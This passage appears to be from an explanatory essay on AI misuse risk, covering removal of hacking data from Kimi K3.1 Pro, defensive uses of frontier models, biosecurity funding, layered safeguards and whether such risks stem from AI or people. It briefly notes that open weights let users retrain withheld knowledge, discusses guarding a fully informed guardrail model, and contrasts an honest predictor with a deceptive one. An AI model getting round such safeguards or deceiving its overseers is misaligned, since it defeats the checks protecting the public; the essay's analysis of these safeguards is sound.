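Developers can also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. That is still well above the 33% its predecessor scored.

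The removal therefore lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained. One likely reason the effect wasn't larger is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that understands software well can work out many attacks without having read about them. Data removal may be more effective for facts that are hard to infer, such as the results of a particular experiment. It also helps most when a company plans to publish the model's weights, as Moonshot did in November, because users can't switch off a safeguard that consists of missing knowledge, though they can train the model on that knowledge.

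Removing data is a particular problem for Scientist AI, because its guardrail can miss dangers the Predictor has not learned about. A possible compromise is to use a fully informed model in the guardrail and give users a less informed one, but someone would then have to protect the informed model from theft.

### Using the same knowledge for defence

Knowledge that helps an attacker can also help a defender. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could repair their software before others had a comparable model. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models took less than three weeks to do the equivalent of a year's testing for ways to break into its systems.

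Defenders have an advantage when they can search their own systems for flaws first and distribute repairs quickly. The advantage is smaller in biology. A predictor could design a good vaccine in an afternoon, but testing it, manufacturing it and giving it to people one at a time would still take months. Nielsen adds that some offensive technologies are simple but very hard to defend against, and Bostrom suggests there may be no effective protection against nuclear weapons.

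Governments have started to invest in defence. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to prevent AI from helping people build biological weapons. The research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining restrictions on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. This is sensible because the measures fail in different ways. Someone using a stolen model, for example, avoids the restrictions on access but still has to buy materials, which can be screened.

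### Is this a risk from AI or from people?

All of this could be called a risk from people. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish the danger of accidents and misuse from the danger of AI that pursues goals against human interests. They cite a system designed to create medicines that researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The system had no goal of making either, and the researchers chose which to ask for.

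The distinction matters for deciding whom to blame and what to change. Removing a machine's goals would not have affected this result, but controlling access to the system or to chemical ingredients might have. The distinction matters less for whether a machine without goals could help cause a catastrophe. If a disaster would have been very unlikely without the machine's answers, and the machine's developers could have foreseen this, the machine is an important part of the cause even though a person made the decision.

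A chemistry textbook can also help a murderer, and few people would ban it. But a sufficiently capable predictor could do things a textbook can't: answer his follow-up questions, find the mistake in his plan and discover something the textbook's author didn't know. It could also do this for millions of people at once. The difference is one of degree, but it matters to Bostrom's argument because the danger depends on how destructive a technology is and how many people can use it.

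Nielsen thinks safety work that makes AI easier to control can hasten the arrival of dangerous knowledge. Human feedback, for example, made chatbots politer and more useful, which helped ChatGPT succeed and intensified the race to build more powerful systems. A convincing proof that a predictor was honest might have the same effect, because people would trust the predictor with more questions. Developers could reply that others will build powerful AI anyway, and that an honest predictor would be better than a deceptive one. That reply is strongest if the developers also control who can use the predictor and help defenders act on its answers before attackers do.
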